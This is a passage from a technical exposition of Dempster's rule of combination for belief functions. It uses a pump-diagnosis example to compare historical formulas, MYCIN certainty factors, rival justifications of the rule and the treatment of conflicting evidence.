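The same holds for W. Dividing one by the other cancels 1 − k, so the combined ratio Pl(M)/Pl(W) is the product of the sources' ratios. The ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5 for the sensor, 1/0.5 = 2 for the inspector and 0.3/1 = 0.3 for the self-test. Their product is 2.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 1.5, which matches 0.682/0.455. Denœux points out that multiplying the ratios makes it easy to find the most plausible answer even on a very large frame, because it avoids calculating the masses on sets of answers.

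The ratio does not show how much evidence there is. A single report that supports M to degree one third also has a ratio of 1.5, with no support for W at all. To recover the masses, we also need the uncommitted mass, which likewise multiplies from source to source before the division by 1 − k. The divisor itself follows from the fact that Pl(W) + Pl(M) − m({W, M}) = 1 for every mass function, because the two plausibilities count the uncommitted mass twice. For the three pump reports, the products are

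Pl(W): 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2

Pl(M): 1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.3

m({W, M}): 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06

The divisor is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.44, as before. The belief in M is (0.3 − 0.06)/0.44 = 0.545, and the belief in W is (0.2 − 0.06)/0.44 = 0.318.

This also proves that the order of the reports does not matter, since multiplication gives the same products in any order. Denœux's general proof uses the "commonality" of a set, which is the total mass on all sets that contain it. Commonalities multiply in the same way on any frame. On the pump's frame, they are the two plausibilities and the uncommitted mass.

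The conflict mass k at each step depends on the order in which the reports are combined. If the inspector's report is combined with the self-test first, k is 0.35, and adding the sensor's report then gives a k of 0.32. Both are smaller than the 0.56 that arises when the self-test comes last. The overall divisor is the same in either order, because 0.65 × 0.677 = 0.44 = 1 − 0.56. Anyone using conflict as a warning sign should therefore calculate it for all the reports together. Denœux gives a measure whose total over the steps is the same in either order, Shafer's "weight of conflict", −ln(1 − k). It is 0.43 + 0.39 = 0.82 when the self-test is combined first and 0 + 0.82 when it comes last.

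### Splitting a mass function into two simple supports

It is also possible to work backwards from a combined mass function to one report for each answer. Take any masses (w, f, u) on W, M and the whole frame, with u greater than 0, and let

s(M) = f/(f + u) = Bel(M)/Pl(M)

s(W) = w/(w + u) = Bel(W)/Pl(W)

Combining a simple support function of degree s(M) for M with one of degree s(W) for W gives back the original masses. To prove it, note that 1 − s(M) = u/(f + u) and 1 − s(W) = u/(w + u). Writing D for (f + u)(w + u), the products that survive are

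M: s(M) × (1 − s(W)) = fu/D

W: s(W) × (1 − s(M)) = wu/D

{W, M}: (1 − s(M)) × (1 − s(W)) = u²/D

The three products share the factor u/D, so they are in the proportions f : w : u. Since f, w and u add up to 1, rescaling the products to total 1 gives f, w and u. No other pair of degrees would work, because Bel(M) = s × Pl(M) for any two opposing reports, and likewise for W.

For the pump, the common divisor of 0.44 cancels, which leaves s(M) = 0.24/0.30 = 0.8 and s(W) = 0.14/0.20 = 0.7. The first value is the combined support from the sensor and the inspector, and the second is the support from the self-test. The split cannot recover the separate supports of 0.6 and 0.5, since many pairs of agreeing reports combine to 0.8.

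The inspector who heard a grinding noise but saw a normal flow rate gave the masses (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). These split into a support of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for M and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for W. If the noise and the flow rate are independent, the inspector should have given 0.625 for the noise alone and 0.4 for the flow rate alone. An inspector who finds 0.625 too high for such a noise has a reason to revise the original masses. But the split does not show that there were two pieces of evidence, since the smudged log entry in the coded-message example had the same masses and was a single item.

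Any number of reports can be reduced to two total weights, one for each answer, as long as each report leaves some mass uncommitted. For the pump, the totals are 1.61 for M and 1.20 for W. The difference, 0.41, is the logarithm of the plausibility ratio of 1.5. A new report can only increase one or both totals, but belief in an answer can still fall because it depends on both.

A Bayesian mass function that gives both answers some probability cannot be split like this, because with u = 0 both degrees would have to be 1, and the rule cannot combine two contradictory certainties. On larger frames, some mass functions with uncommitted mass don't split either. Suppose a pump either works, has a worn bearing or has a leaking seal, and a source puts 0.4 on {bearing, seal}, 0.4 on {seal, working} and 0.2 on the whole frame. Building this mass function from simple support functions would require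 one for each pair, but combining them would also put mass on {seal}, where the source puts none.

### Two people who are 40% sure

Suppose two technicians examine the pump independently and each says, "I am 40% sure it is faulty." The combined result depends on which of the two senses from the last section they mean.

| What each technician means | Masses from each (W, M, uncommitted) | Combined masses |
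|---|---|---|
| Some reason to suspect a fault, none to think the pump works | (0, 0.4, 0.6) | (0, 0.64, 0.36) |
| 40% of such pumps are faulty and 60% are fine | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.69, 0.31, 0) |

Under the first meaning, the combined belief in a fault is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. Under the second, the conflict mass is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, and the combined belief is 0.16/0.52 = 0.31. The second technician's statement therefore raises the belief in a fault under the first meaning and lowers it under the second. If ten technicians made the same statement, the belief would be 0.994 under the first meaning and 0.017 under the second.

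If the first technician has the first meaning in mind and the other has the second, the combined masses are (0.47, 0.53, 0). Dempster's rule multiplies the uncommitted masses of the two reports, so if either report is Bayesian, with an uncommitted mass of zero, the result is Bayesian too.

The 0.31 can mislead because the calculation treats 40% as evidence against a fault, since it is less than one half. If only 5% of all pumps are faulty, a noise that raises the probability to 40% is strong evidence for a fault, and a second, independent noise of the same strength should raise it to about 89%. Someone who gives such a percentage has usually already taken the base rate into account, so multiplying two of them counts it twice.

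### Hooper's witnesses and Lambert's correction

The formula for agreeing reports is almost three centuries older than Dempster's articles. George Hooper, an English bishop, published it anonymously in 1699 in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*. Shafer (1986), in *The combination of evidence*, dates the formula to the 1680s and treats it as the simplest case in which belief functions combine evidence differently from Bayesian probability.

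Hooper measured a report's credibility in money. Suppose someone reports that a merchant has come into £1,200, and the merchant would give up a sixth of the sum to insure against the report being false. The report is then worth £1,000 for certain, or five sixths of full certainty. A second, equally credible witness supplies five sixths of the missing £200, which leaves 1/36 of full certainty missing. Two witnesses together therefore give 35/36, and three give 215/216. By the same reasoning, the pump's sensor leaves 0.4 of full certainty missing, and the inspector supplies half of that.

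Hooper also considered witnesses whose credibility is 1/2. Two of them have a combined credibility of 3/4, and ten have 1023/1024. He put the odds with twenty at over two million to one, but that is the figure for twenty-one. He multiplied the credibilities for hearsay, where one person repeats what another said, as Shafer did for his neighbour's memory of the quarry. Hooper then applied both rules to oral tradition. A story might lose half its certainty over 240 years of retelling, but if ten separate lines of retelling agree, their combined credibility is 1023/1024. This result would be unreliable if the ten lines shared a source.

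Hooper's formula does not cover witnesses who contradict each other. Jacob Bernoulli, whose *Ars Conjectandi* of 1713 contains the same formula for agreeing evidence, also tried to handle arguments on both sides. Prevost and Lhuilier explain in *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage*, read in Berlin in 1797, that his formula for conflicting arguments can give a statement a positive probability even when one argument proves with certainty that it is false. This happens because Bernoulli counted impossible combinations, in which one argument proves the statement and another proves its opposite.

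Lambert had corrected the mistake in 1764. He divided each witness's testimony into v cases in which it establishes the truth of what the witness says, m cases in which it establishes the opposite and i cases in which it establishes nothing. For two witnesses who make the same statement, with v′, m′ and i′ for the second, the credibility of the statement is

(vv′ + vi′ + v′i)/(vv′ + vi′ + v′i + ii′ + mm′ + mi′ + m′i)

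The denominator leaves out vm′ and mv′, the two impossible combinations. If v, m and i sum to 1, the denominator equals 1 − k, and the formula is Dempster's rule for two possible answers. When two witnesses contradicted each other, Lambert swapped v and m for one of them.

Prevost and Lhuilier claim that Hooper's paper contains the same error as Bernoulli's. They argue that two witnesses who agree on a yes-or-no question are either both right or both wrong, so the calculation should include only those two possibilities. By this calculation, two witnesses who each tell the truth five times in six have a combined credibility of 25/(25 + 1) = 25/26, which is less than Hooper's 35/36.

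This objection is correct if the remaining sixth consists of false statements. If it consists of statements that prove nothing, Lambert's formula with v = 5, i = 1 and m = 0 gives (25 + 5 + 5)/36, which is Hooper's answer. The dispute comes from the same ambiguity as the technicians' 40%. With truthfulness of 40% and no insignificant cases, Prevost and Lhuilier's formula gives 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31. Such witnesses are wrong more often than right, so when they agree, they are more likely to be wrong.

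### Certainty factors in MYCIN

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify the bacteria behind an infection. Each rule's conclusion had a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1, positive for evidence supporting a hypothesis and negative for evidence against it. Gordon and Shortliffe proposed keeping the numbers but combining them with Dempster's rule. A certainty factor of 0.4 would become a simple support function of degree 0.4 for the hypothesis, and −0.4 would become one of degree 0.4 for its negation.

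For evidence on the same side, this changes nothing, because MYCIN already used Hooper's formula. When the evidence conflicts, with support s for a hypothesis and t against it, MYCIN's formula was

(s − t)/(1 − the smaller of s and t)

The first two rows below and the general result for equal opposing evidence come from the chapter, and the pump's figures follow from the same formulas.

| Evidence | MYCIN's certainty factor | Dempster: belief for | Dempster: belief against | Dempster: uncommitted |
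|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for and 0.7 for | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 for and 0.8 against | −0.667 | 0.118 | 0.706 | 0.176 |
| Pump: 0.8 for a fault and 0.7 against | 0.333 | 0.545 | 0.318 | 0.136 |
| 0.5 for and 0.5 against | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When evidence supports both diagnoses, Dempster's rule reduces the support for both but leaves some for each, whereas MYCIN's formula cancels the weaker side completely and reduces the stronger one. Gordon and Shortliffe prefer Dempster's rule mainly because equal evidence on both sides should not have the same effect as no evidence.

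The algebra of two answers shows exactly what MYCIN loses. When the evidence favors a fault, so that s is greater than t, the certainty factor is

(s − t)/(1 − t) = 1 − (1 − s)/(1 − t) = 1 − Pl(W)/Pl(M)

For the pump, this is 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.333. The certainty factor is therefore equivalent to the plausibility ratio, or to the difference between the two weights of evidence, but it discards their total. This loss doesn't affect which of two answers is more plausible, because that depends only on the ratio, and later reports multiply the ratio in the same way under both methods. The loss does matter to a doctor who wants to know whether a score near zero means that the tests disagree or that nobody has done any.

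With more than two possible answers, the methods can also give different degrees of support to the leading one. Gordon and Shortliffe work through an example in which exactly one of three organisms, *Pseudomonas*, staphylococcus or streptococcus, is responsible. Two rules confirm streptococcus to degrees 0.4 and 0.3, which combine to 0.58. The other rules concern the first two organisms and mostly count against them. Dempster's rule raises the belief in streptococcus to 0.704, because evidence against two of the three organisms supports the third. MYCIN would have left it at 0.58, because its formula does not apply evidence about one organism to another. Dempster's answer is better here, provided the list of three is complete.

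These interactions make the calculation take longer. J. A. Barnett had warned that the time needed to apply the rule directly grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. His solution, which Gordon and Shortliffe adopt, is to combine all the evidence for each organism, then all the evidence against it, then those two results, and finally the results for the different organisms. The time then grows only in proportion to the number of organisms. Gordon and Shortliffe had not yet built this into MYCIN when they wrote the chapter.

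## The assumptions that justify the rule

Dempster's rule follows from ordinary probability if we treat every report like Betty's, with some chance that the source is trustworthy and some chance that its report proves nothing. The sensor shows a fault and is trustworthy with probability 0.6. The self-test reports "working" and is trustworthy with probability 0.7. If their errors are unrelated, these probabilities multiply, which gives four cases:

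| Sensor | Self-test | Probability | What follows | Probability after removing the impossible case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | Trustworthy | 0.42 | Contradiction | 0 |
| Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | 0.18 | M | 0.310 |
| Untrustworthy | Trustworthy | 0.28 | W | 0.483 |
| Untrustworthy | Untrustworthy | 0.12 | Nothing | 0.207 |

The pump cannot be both working and malfunctioning, so at least one source is untrustworthy this time. Removing the case where both are trustworthy leaves a total of 0.58. Dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.58 gives the last column, which is exactly what Dempster's rule gives for these two reports, so on this account normalisation is ordinary conditioning.

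The calculation also lowers the probability that each of the conflicting sources is trustworthy, from 0.6 to 0.31 for the sensor and from 0.7 to 0.483 for the self-test. But when the sensor and the inspector agree, all four cases remain possible, so the sensor's probability stays at 0.6. Much of the criticism of the rule stems from the fact that contradiction lowers our trust in a source but agreement does not raise it.

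### Randomly coded messages

In his 1967 derivation, Dempster multiplied the probabilities first and then removed the contradictory cases. Wilson (2013), in the 1993 paper *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, objects to this order because someone who knows what the sensor and the self-test reported also knows that they cannot both be trustworthy, and so is not justified in treating them as independent. The probabilities being multiplied must therefore be those that held before the reports came in.

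In Shafer's coded-message example, two sources, Betty and Jane, each choose a true statement about the pump, and Sally encodes each statement with a separate, randomly chosen code. Her two choices are independent when she makes them. Once the messages arrive, we decode them with every possible pair of codes, and some pairs produce statements that contradict each other. Because both original statements were true, Sally cannot have used those pairs, so we condition on her having used one of the others.

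The sensor and the self-test are the simplest case because each has only two codes, one that decodes to a definite diagnosis and one that decodes to "working or malfunctioning". The same reasoning applies to evidence with more possible meanings, such as the smudged log entry with masses (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Its three readings and the sensor's two codes make six pairs. Only the pair of a trustworthy sensor and the reading "sound" is contradictory, and its chance is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The pairs that imply a malfunction have a total chance of 0.68, so the belief in M is 0.68/0.88 = 0.773.

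Shafer uses the example to state two conditions for the rule. First, the codes must be independent, which would fail if a shared power supply could disable the sensor and the self-test together. Second, there must be no systematic bias in how the messages interact. If Betty knew Sally's code, she could choose a true statement whose encoded form decodes to falsehoods under most of the other codes. Likewise, Jane's choice of statement must not depend on the code Sally used for Betty.

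The first condition can hold while the second fails. Suppose the self-test runs every hour, and a clerk who has seen the sensor's fault reading waits for a printout that says "working" and forwards only that printout. Each run may fail independently of the sensor. But a contradictory printout will eventually turn up whether or not the sensor is trustworthy, so it is no evidence against the sensor. The probability that the sensor is trustworthy should therefore stay at 0.6 and not fall to 0.31. The three-prisoners puzzle, discussed later with Bayes's rule, involves the same kind of bias.

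Shafer also restricts the use of known frequencies. If we know that 40% of pumps with a certain noise are faulty, chance determines whether the pump is faulty, not just what the evidence means. Chance cannot independently determine this a second time through the fault rate for pumps of the same age. He concludes that the rule should not combine belief functions if more than one of them is based on such a frequency. This rules out multiplying two ordinary probabilities of a malfunction, although the formula permits it.

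Wilson accepts that the coded messages put the two steps in the right order, but doubts that they help much in practice. It is often hard to tell whether a piece of evidence resembles a coded message, and even harder to tell whether two such vague comparisons involve independent codes.

### Belief as the probability of proof

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, describes the calculation in terms of logic. Each piece of evidence assigns probabilities to possible sets of axioms, and the belief in a statement is the total probability of the sets that imply it. For example, a sensor supplies the axiom "the pump is malfunctioning" if it is trustworthy and no axiom if it is not. Dempster's rule combines one set of axioms from each source and discards the combinations that contradict themselves. The resulting belief is the probability that the evidence proves the statement, given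 that the evidence is consistent.

Pearl argues that conditioning on consistency makes sense for coded messages, because both originals were true, but not for a construction schedule. There, the probabilities are the chances that various resources will become unavailable, and a planner wants to know how likely it is that some decision will be forced. Using the pump's numbers, suppose there is a 0.6 chance that a worn part will force a plant to stop the pump next month, and an independent 0.7 chance that a large order will force the plant to keep it running. The 0.42 is then the probability that the plant cannot meet both demands. Conditioning on consistency would discard this outcome, which is the one the planner most needs to know about.

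In diagnosis, by contrast, the contradictory cases really are impossible, because the pump has only one actual state. But diagnosis is open to Pearl's earlier objection that an engineer wants the probability of a malfunction, not the probability that one can be proved. The only natural question Pearl found that requires both parts of the calculation is how likely it is, once a project is finished, that a certain decision had been unavoidable.

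Shafer replies that "probability of provability" suggests a frequency that does not exist. Witnesses like Betty are reliable 90% of the time, but they will not prove 90% of the time that a tree fell on Shafer's car. Likewise, at the earlier fault rate of 5%, the sensor proves a fault in 3% of all cases, not 60%.

This doesn't answer Pearl's question of why an engineer should want the number. Shafer's only answer is that a direct probability is often unavailable.

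### Independence in a full probability model

Ruspini (1986), in *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning*, derived a generalisation of Dempster's rule from conventional independence assumptions. His possible worlds describe both the state of a system and what observers know about it. Shafer restates the condition for two witnesses. For the pump, it requires that "the sensor is trustworthy and shows a fault" be independent of "the inspector is trustworthy and reports a fault", and likewise for every other such pair except contradictory ones, which never occur together.

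This condition can be checked with a known fault rate, and it fails by a wide margin. If 5% of pumps malfunction, the probability that the sensor is trustworthy and shows a fault is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The corresponding probability for the inspector is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Independence would make the joint probability 0.03 × 0.025 = 0.00075. But if the two sources fail independently of each other and of the pump's state, both events occur in 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.5% of all cases, which is twenty times as often. Even with a fault rate of one half, the joint probability is twice the product. The two events are dependent because a trustworthy sensor and a trustworthy inspector both report the pump's true state.

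Shafer makes the same point about two witnesses to the fallen tree, but treats it as a reason to omit from the model the probability that the tree fell. He objects that such fictional probabilities undermine the independence judgements that do have some evidence behind them. His position is coherent, but it makes the rule harder to justify, because the errors must be unrelated and we must also lack a usable fault rate.

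Hunter (2013), in *Dempster-Shafer vs. Probabilistic Logic*, also found that familiar independence assumptions do not guarantee that Dempster's rule agrees with probabilistic logic. Hunter gives sufficient conditions for agreement and shows that removing any one of them allows disagreement. In one example, the hypotheses start out equally likely and the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, yet the two methods give radically different answers.

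### Wilson's derivation from four requirements

Wilson's own justification dispenses with codes. He looks for a way of assigning probabilities to the combined cases, such as "sensor trustworthy, self-test untrustworthy", that meets four requirements. Contradictory cases must get probability zero, and so must any case that includes something a source has already ruled out. The other two requirements carry most of the argument:

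- **Assumption A.** If we rule out one of a source's possibilities and rescale the others, it makes no difference whether we do so before or after combining the sources.
- **Assumption B.** If one source has two possibilities and all the others are certain, and nothing conflicts, then the certain sources leave that source's probabilities unchanged.

Wilson proves that Dempster's rule, including normalisation, is the only rule that satisfies all four. The full proof is long, but the pump needs only a few lines. Let x be the combined probability that only the sensor is trustworthy, y that only the self-test is, and z that neither is. Suppose we rule out a trustworthy self-test. What remains of the self-test is certain and uninformative, so by B the sensor keeps its odds of 0.6 to 0.4. By A, the same odds must already hold between x and z. The same argument with the roles exchanged gives the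 odds between y and z. Therefore

x/z = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5

y/z = 0.7/0.3 = 2.33

x + y + z = 1

The solution is x = 0.310, y = 0.483 and z = 0.207, as in the table of four cases.

Assumption B is harmless here, since a self-test that we know to be uninformative should not affect our view of the sensor. It is much less plausible for sources that agree. Suppose the inspector is certainly trustworthy and reports a fault, so the pump is certainly malfunctioning. The sensor also shows a fault, and under B its probability of being trustworthy stays at 0.6. Wilson argues that evidence that does not conflict with a source gives no reason to revise the source's probabilities. But a trustworthy sensor had to show a fault, whereas an untrustworthy one might not have. If an untrustworthy sensor shows a fault half the time, the probability that this one is trustworthy should rise to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

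Wilson worries more about assumption A, which he calls a rather strong requirement, and he does not claim to know when it should hold. He notes that the proof still works if one applies the assumptions only to simple support functions, or only to evidence without conflict. He also thinks the rule is unreasonable for at least some Bayesian mass functions.

Shafer had earlier commented on a related argument by Wilson, who judged the witnesses' independence after hearing their testimony. Shafer prefers to judge independence once, before the testimony, and then condition, because people can find opposite judgements about conditional independence equally plausible.

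### Voorbraak's agreeing sensors

In *Partial Probability* (1999), Frans Voorbraak argues that Dempster's rule requires "equal confirmation" as well as independent sources. Equal confirmation means that the reports leave the probability of every combination of reliable and unreliable sources unchanged. His argument draws on his earlier article, *On the justification of Dempster's rule of combination* (1991).

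Voorbraak's example is a vehicle with three sensors that each measure the distance to the nearest obstacle as a whole number of centimetres from 0 to 999. Each sensor works half the time and otherwise returns a number unrelated to the true distance. All three return 454. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 that the distance is 454, which is less than the 0.95 the vehicle needs to act. But three faulty sensors would almost never return the same number by chance. With what he considers fairly weak assumptions about the failures, the confidence is about 0.999999. If only two of the three agree, he gets about 0.998, whereas Dempster's rule gives 0.6.

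Deriving the masses from error rates does not solve the problem. With 1,000 possible distances, the likelihood-ratio formula assigns a support of 0.999 to a single reading of 454, although a single sensor is right only about half the time.

The effect is smaller with two possible answers, because sources often agree by chance. If half of all pumps malfunction and an untrustworthy source picks one of the two answers at random, the sensor and the inspector are certain to agree when both are trustworthy and agree with probability 0.5 otherwise. The prior probability that neither is trustworthy is 0.2, and their agreement lowers it to (0.2 × 0.5)/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.154. The probability that at least one is trustworthy therefore rises from 0.8 to 0.846, while Dempster's rule leaves it at 0.8.

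For the sensor and the self-test, which disagree, the same model gives exactly Dempster's answer. Each of the three possible cases has an even chance of producing a disagreement, so observing one leaves their proportions unchanged. Equal confirmation can therefore hold when two reports conflict and fail when they agree, which is surprising because the rule is notorious for its treatment of conflict. The exact match depends on an even fault rate.

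Voorbraak also considers the independence assumption unrealistic for sensors, because the movement of the vehicle or the shape of an obstacle can disturb all three at once. In *Combining Unreliable Pieces of Evidence*, Voorbraak (1995) even calls the rule invalid. He proposes instead to state the extra assumptions explicitly and keep them as weak as possible. For example, one could assume only that agreement does not make it more likely that all three sensors have failed. This gives a confidence of at least 0.875 without requiring that agreement leave the probability of failure unchanged.

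"Invalid" seems too strong for sources like Betty, when nobody knows what they would have said if they were unreliable. Even then, we would usually trust two strangers more if they independently described the same unlikely detail. Their agreement is evidence about their reliability that Dempster's rule doesn't use.

### The spy's two codebooks

Laskey tests the coded message with an example in which a spy tries to find out whether an enemy will attack at dawn. The spy learns that there will be an attack, learns that there will not, or cannot tell. The spy then encodes the finding, using code 1 with probability 1/3 and code 2 with probability 2/3, and we receive the word BANANA.

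Under the first codebook, BANANA means "cannot tell" in code 1 and "no attack" in code 2. The belief in "no attack" is therefore 2/3, and 1/3 is uncommitted. The second codebook changes only code 1, where BANANA now stands for both "no attack" and "cannot tell". BANANA is still inconclusive in code 1 and still means "no attack" in code 2, so the belief function is the same.

A Bayesian gets different results. Suppose that before the message arrived, the odds that the spy had found "no attack" rather than "cannot tell" were a to 1. With the first codebook, a finding of "no attack" produces BANANA only under code 2, and "cannot tell" produces it only under code 1. The odds become

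(a × 2/3)/(1/3) = 2a to 1

With the second codebook, "no attack" produces BANANA under either code, so the odds become

(a × 1/3 + a × 2/3)/(1/3) = 3a to 1

Shafer's side can reply that nobody gave probabilities for what the spy found, so there is nothing to multiply. Equal beliefs are still hard to accept here, because the second codebook favors "no attack" more strongly whatever positive value a has.

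Laskey also explains when the two approaches agree. If every code decodes the message in only one way, the mass on a set equals the Bayesian probability that the set was the original message, provided that all possible messages were equally likely beforehand. Combining two messages by Dempster's rule also requires that learning one original message would tell us nothing about the other. Laskey calls these assumptions "implicit but untenable". For the pump, the second assumption would mean that a true statement from the inspector tells us nothing about what a true statement from the sensor would be, although both describe the same machine. On Laskey's analysis, a reader who rejects equal beliefs for the two codebooks should also reject the way the theory gets beliefs from its standard examples.

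### Justifications without probability

Some authors, including Smets, avoid these disputes by justifying the rule from properties of the masses alone. In Smets's version of the theory, the "transferable belief model", new evidence moves mass from a set to its subsets (Smets, 2000, *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*). If a witness supports "Phil or Tom is the killer" to degree 0.7 and we learn that Phil is innocent, the 0.7 moves to "Tom is the killer".

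Smets then requires that when evidence rules out some answers, the masses move in the way that commits us to as little as possible while reducing the plausibility of those answers to zero. He also requires that the order in which the evidence arrives not matter. He reports that the transfers produced by Dempster's rule form the largest family that includes this kind of conditioning and in which order makes no difference.

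For the pump, the self-test moves 70% of each mass to the part of the set it supports that is compatible with "working". The sensor's 0.4 on the whole frame splits into 0.28 on W and 0.12 that stays uncommitted. Its 0.6 on M splits into 0.18 that stays on M and 0.42 that moves to the empty set, because M and "working" do not overlap. Smets leaves the 0.42 there, where it can measure the conflict between the sources or reflect the possibility that the true answer is missing from the frame.

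The derivation therefore stops before normalisation. Smets had elsewhere proposed to justify normalisation by combining the evidence as if the frame might be incomplete, and then conditioning on its being complete. Wilson calls this pretence "perverse" when we know from the start that the frame is complete. He also says that someone who doubts that the frame is complete can add "none of these" to the list of answers. Shafer likewise finds no justification for normalisation in Smets's work, whereas with the coded messages it can be explained as conditioning.

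Pichon and Denœux (2010) extend the idea of minimal commitment in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*. They break each mass function into factors, one for each set of answers other than the whole frame. For a simple support function of degree s, the factor for its hypothesis is 1 − s, and all the others are 1. They consider rules that apply one fixed operation to each pair of matching factors and that change nothing when a report with no evidence is added. They prove that the operation can never give more than the product of the two factors, because a larger result would make some combinations invalid mass functions. Multiplication is therefore the least committed choice. The sensor and the inspector have factors of 0.4 and 0.5 for M, and their product, 0.2, is the uncommitted mass we found before.

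Taking the smaller factor would leave 0.4 uncommitted, which is more cautious, but it violates the requirement about empty reports. The masses (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) have a factor of 1.33 on the empty set, which cancels the conflict between their support for W and for M. A report with no evidence has a factor of 1 there, so taking the smaller of the two would remove the cancellation and create a conflict mass of 0.25, even though the empty report adds no evidence.

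Pichon and Denœux concede that the requirement to combine factors set by set is harder to motivate than the requirement about empty reports. They defend it by arguing that each factor represents an elementary piece of evidence about one proposition. Their proof excludes mass functions that assign no mass to the whole frame, such as Bayesian ones, although discounting these very slightly would make the proof apply. Like Smets's argument, it supports only the unnormalised version of the rule. They point out that several earlier axiomatic proofs also support only this version, even though the name "Dempster's rule" is used loosely in them.

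Derivations that avoid probability still need independence. Both approaches assume that the pieces of evidence are "distinct", which Smets admits is "an ill-defined concept". With the reliability derivation, an engineer can at least look for causes that would make two sources fail together, but the axioms provide no similar check. If the inspector had only read the sensor's display, the two mass functions would not show this, and the rule would still multiply 0.4 by 0.5 to get 0.2.

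## What happens when reports conflict, and the rival rules

Suppose a better vibration sensor supports "malfunctioning" to degree 0.99, and a better self-test supports "working" to degree 0.99. The conflict mass is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so Dempster's rule divides the remaining products by only 0.0199:

m(M) = 0.99 × 0.01/0.0199 = 0.4975

m(W) = 0.99 × 0.01/0.0199 = 0.4975

m({W, M}) = 0.01 × 0.01/0.0199 = 0.005

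These masses are almost the same as those for a pump from a batch in which exactly half the pumps malfunction. An engineer who sees only the combined masses cannot tell whether they came from a precise statistic or from two instruments that flatly contradict each other.

### Two nearly certain reports

The even split is correct if each source is trustworthy 99% of the time and their errors are unrelated. Because the reports conflict, at least one source has failed. Both very rarely fail together, so probably only one has, and nothing indicates which.

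But the contradiction is also a reason to doubt the 99% ratings. Suppose there is a 5% chance that both ratings should have been 50%, that half of all pumps malfunction, and that an untrustworthy source picks an answer at random. Two sources correctly rated at 99% contradict each other about 1% of the time, while two that should be rated 50% do so 37.5% of the time. After a contradiction, the chance that the ratings are wrong rises from 5% to about 66%, and the chance that neither source is trustworthy is about 22%. Dempster's rule puts that second chance at only 0.5% because it treats the 99% ratings as fixed.

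The combined beliefs are also very sensitive to the exact ratings. If the sensor's support for M rises from 0.99 to 0.999, Bel(M) jumps from 0.4975 to 0.909 and Bel(W) falls to 0.090, because the rule multiplies plausibility ratios. The sensor now gives W a plausibility of 0.001 and the self-test gives M a plausibility of 0.01, so M is ten times as plausible as W, whereas the two were equally plausible before. In terms of reliability, a source that fails once in a thousand times disagrees with one that fails once in a hundred, so the second is ten times as likely to be at fault.

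That reasoning is sound, but few people can judge whether a source deserves 0.99 or 0.999. For a report of degree s for M and an opposing report of degree t, the rate at which Bel(M) changes with s is

(1 − t)/(1 − st)²

The rate is 0.89 for the original sensor and self-test, with masses of 0.6 and 0.7, and about 25 when both masses are 0.99. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (Sulc, 2026) considers changes to any single mass in two equally strong opposing reports. A combined mass can change by up to 1/(1 − k) times as much, which is 1.33 times when k is 0.25 and about 5,000 times when k is 0.9998.

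If two conflicting reports are both certain, k is 1 and the rule requires dividing zero by zero. No value is a natural choice for the result, because the limit depends on how the reports approach certainty. If the sensor has a chance e of being untrustworthy and the self-test has a chance c × e, Bel(M) approaches c/(1 + c) as e approaches zero. This limit is 0.5 when c = 1 and 0.909 when c = 10, and other values of c give every other number between 0 and 1. A program that returns 0.5 for two certain, conflicting reports therefore relies on an assumption that is not part of the rule.

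Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulate Dempster's rule by randomly drawing whether each of two opposing sources has decisive evidence, and redrawing whenever both do. With two reports of 0.99, such a simulation discards 98% of its draws. If both reports are certain, it discards every draw and never ends.

### Conflict as a warning sign

An engineer could guard against all this by reporting k alongside the combined masses. The weight of conflict, −ln(1 − k), is easier to read when k is close to 1. It is 0.82 for the original three reports and 3.92 for the two reports of 0.99. If both of those reports rise to 0.999, k increases only from 0.980 to 0.998, but the weight of conflict increases to 6.2.

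Neither number alone shows that something is wrong, because both grow with the number of reports. Suppose a malfunctioning pump has several independent sensors, each of which is trustworthy 60% of the time and otherwise gives a random answer, so it is right 80% of the time. The first three rows below show the expected split between M and W, and the last row shows an unusual one.

| Sensors | Reports for M and W | k | Weight of conflict | Bel(M) |
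|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 and 1 | 0.585 | 0.88 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 8 and 2 | 0.839 | 1.83 | 0.996 |
| 20 | 16 and 4 | 0.974 | 3.67 | 0.99998 |
| 10 | 5 and 5 | 0.980 | 3.89 | 0.497 |

Twenty sensors that behave as expected produce nearly the same k as ten sensors that split evenly. *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* describes the same difficulty, in which the conflict mass tends to 1 after many combinations and one can no longer tell a real problem from the effect of repeated multiplication. Dividing the weight of conflict by the number of reports helps, because it gives about 0.18 in each of the first three rows and 0.39 in the last.

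Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, argues that k does not measure conflict between sources, because two identical mass functions can have a positive k. The inspector who heard a grinding noise but saw a normal flow rate had the masses (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). If a second inspector reports the same masses, the two agree completely, but k is 0.2. For ten such inspectors, k is 0.89. The conflict arises because each report partly supports both answers.

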